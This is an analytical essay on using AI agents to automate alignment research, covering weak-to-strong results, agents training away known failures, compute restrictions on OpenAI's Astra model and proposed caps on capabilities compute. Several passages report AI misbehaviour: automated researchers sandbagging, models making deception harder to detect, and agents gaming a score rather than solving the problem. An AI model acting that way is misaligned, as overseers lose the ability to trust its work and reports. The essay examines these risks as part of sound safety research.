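The gap is the difference between how well the weak model does on its own and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. For example, if the weak model reaches 60% accuracy and the strong model reaches 80%, recovering 23% of the gap means reaching 64.6%, and recovering 97% means reaching 79.4%.

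In April 2026 Anthropic published results from a team of Claude agents that it had assigned to this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings in a common forum. People gave them the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed every experiment.

| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
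|---|---|---|
| Time | About a week | 800 hours in total |
| Gap recovered | 23% | 97% |
| Reported compute cost | Not given | About $18,000 |

The agents did much better than the researchers, but it isn't clear that they cost less. If a researcher costs $2,000 per working day, two cost $20,000 for a week, not counting the compute for their experiments. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours, and the researchers might have recovered more than 23% if they had continued for ten weeks.

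The larger saving is in people's time. A lab studying 50 such problems at once would need 100 researchers to match the human side of this comparison. With agents, it would need about $900,000 of compute and enough people to choose the problems, write the scoring and check the results. The $18,000 doesn't include that human work, which could be the hardest part.

Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a serious limitation because those are the models labs need to supervise. Agents that run hundreds of experiments to improve one score may find methods that work better on the test than on the underlying problem. Anthropic could require agents to test their best method on a second set of models before reporting a result, although this would make the research more expensive.

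Even a method that did transfer could fail in the most important cases. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes how a strong model can become confidently wrong on examples in the weak model's blind spots. It tests four training pipelines and argues that average accuracy isn't enough to understand these failures. For example, if a weak supervisor consistently mislabels one rare kind of dangerous request, the strong model could learn the mistake and still recover nearly all of the gap. The paper suggests tracking how much the strong model's confidence varies as an early warning.

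### Fixing the failures people already know about

A later experiment more closely resembled the training of a real product. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents tried to train away ten known kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, flattering users and complying with jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards). For most of the work, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one failure at a time.

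In another early test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model's alignment scores approached those of the released version. Published training pipelines for open-weight models use 100 to 1,000 times as much data in their alignment stages. The paper also suggests that current agents might not need guidance from experienced researchers on work like this.

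If that holds up, labs could delegate a useful part of safety research to agents now. But the ten scores cover only the ten failures the agents were trying to fix, and according to the paper, the finding doesn't directly apply to alignment overall. A model that stopped flattering users in the test might still flatter them in long conversations, which the test didn't include. Someone also had to notice each failure, describe it and build a test for it before an agent could start.

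### Is safety as easy to delegate?

OpenAI's hopeful view is that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The two experiments partly support this. Much safety work consists of building datasets, running evaluations and trying variations on a training method, and agents already do similar work well elsewhere in a lab.

The main objection is that agents do best when they have a clear score, and many safety questions lack one. Capabilities researchers can usually test whether a new model writes better code, but safety researchers want to know whether a model would behave well in situations nobody has tested, and the model may be trying to hide the answer. Chan and colleagues point out that hidden misbehavior makes it hard to tell whether safety is improving. An agent told to reduce deceptive answers could improve the score by making the model more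 honest or by making its deception harder to detect.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) takes a pessimistic view and cites an online post suggesting that alignment may be harder to automate than capabilities because some alignment tasks are "unsafe to verify". For example, a lab can't safely release a dangerous model to find out whether a safeguard would contain it. The paper also cites a 2025 Anthropic post on how automated researchers could subtly "sandbag", or deliberately do worse work than they are capable of. Sandbagging would be easier to hide in safety research because good safety research is hard to recognize.

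This objection can be overstated, because capabilities research also includes questions without a clear score. People still choose what to build next, and METR found agents' designs for new evaluations useless whatever the purpose. The relative pace of safety and capabilities research depends on how much of each agents can speed up. Suppose agents make 90% of capabilities work four times as fast, but only 50% of safety work. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research becomes 3.1 times as fast and safety research 1.6 times, so safety research falls behind even though it speeds up.

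The shares in that example are invented, but labs could measure the real ones. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the difference between safety and capabilities research. They consider tests of agents and staff surveys the easiest places to start. Anthropic could divide the answers to its March staff poll by team with almost no extra work, then do the same with the categories in its automation index.

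OpenAI does not rely on agents to close the gap. It wrote in September that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". The same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. But he also thinks the need to build defenses is the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models.

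Kahn calls this circular because it uses more powerful AI to address the dangers of powerful AI. It would be less circular if a lab used its current models for safety research before training stronger ones. Whether that is enough depends on which safety problems current agents can solve. The experiment on ten known failures gives reason to expect progress on problems that people have described well, but much less reason to expect it on failures that nobody has found yet.

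### When OpenAI restricted one class of models

Slowing capabilities research is the other way to help safety keep up, but OpenAI's data from August 2026 shows one difficulty with this. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the company's term for a very serious level of risk. OpenAI then required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments.

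Over the following week, Astra's compute for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while other models used 17.2% more and offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI doesn't give the starting shares in words, but these three percentages are enough to work them out. With the total before the restriction set at 100:

| Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 |
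| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The restriction cut Astra's compute by more than half but total compute by only about 2%. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models. It also says staff described finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

The restriction may have slowed research by more than 2%. Researchers had presumably chosen Astra because they considered it the best use of those chips, so the replacement work was probably worth less to them. The figures also cover only some reinforcement learning, for one week.

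The starting point was also unusual, because it came soon after OpenAI's July pause in training. From July 20 to August 6, most of Astra's compute in these figures went to testing safety and security improvements, so some of the later fall may have happened because those tests were finished. The 59.2% fall can't be read as a drop in capabilities research, because part of what fell was safety work.

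### Buying time for safety

If labs can reassign chips this easily, restricting one model won't reliably free up compute for safety. A lab would have to limit capabilities research across all its models, or decide in advance where the freed chips should go. OpenAI writes that discussions about pace should cover how to use compute affected by new controls.

Larsen and Dean propose the first option. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or very fast takeoff, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

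A cap depends on accurate records. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would fail if companies tried to evade it, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is small compared with the 64% for capabilities research in their example, but larger than the 4% for other research. Auditors could therefore enforce a cap on capabilities research and still be unable to tell whether a lab's safety research had grown or shrunk.

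Safety research has so little compute now that giving it much more could slow other research only slightly. Moving 6 percentage points of Anthropic's research compute to safety would double safety's share, from 6% to 12%, and cut the compute for other research by about 6%. If Redwood Research's formula for how progress depends on compute applied equally to both, safety research would become 37% faster and other research would slow by 3%.

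But safety research may benefit less from extra chips than the formula assumes. Tadepalli notes that compute is useless without researchers who have something worth running on it. If safety research depends on compute only half as much as the formula implies, doubling its chips would speed up the research by 17%. A team that spends most of its time working out what to test needs more people, or more time before the next model arrives.

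Both companies have said they want those months to be available. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards. How much a slowdown helps will depend partly on what the agents do during it. If a lab stopped a training run but let its agents keep optimizing the next one, it could resume with better training methods without having made any progress on safety.
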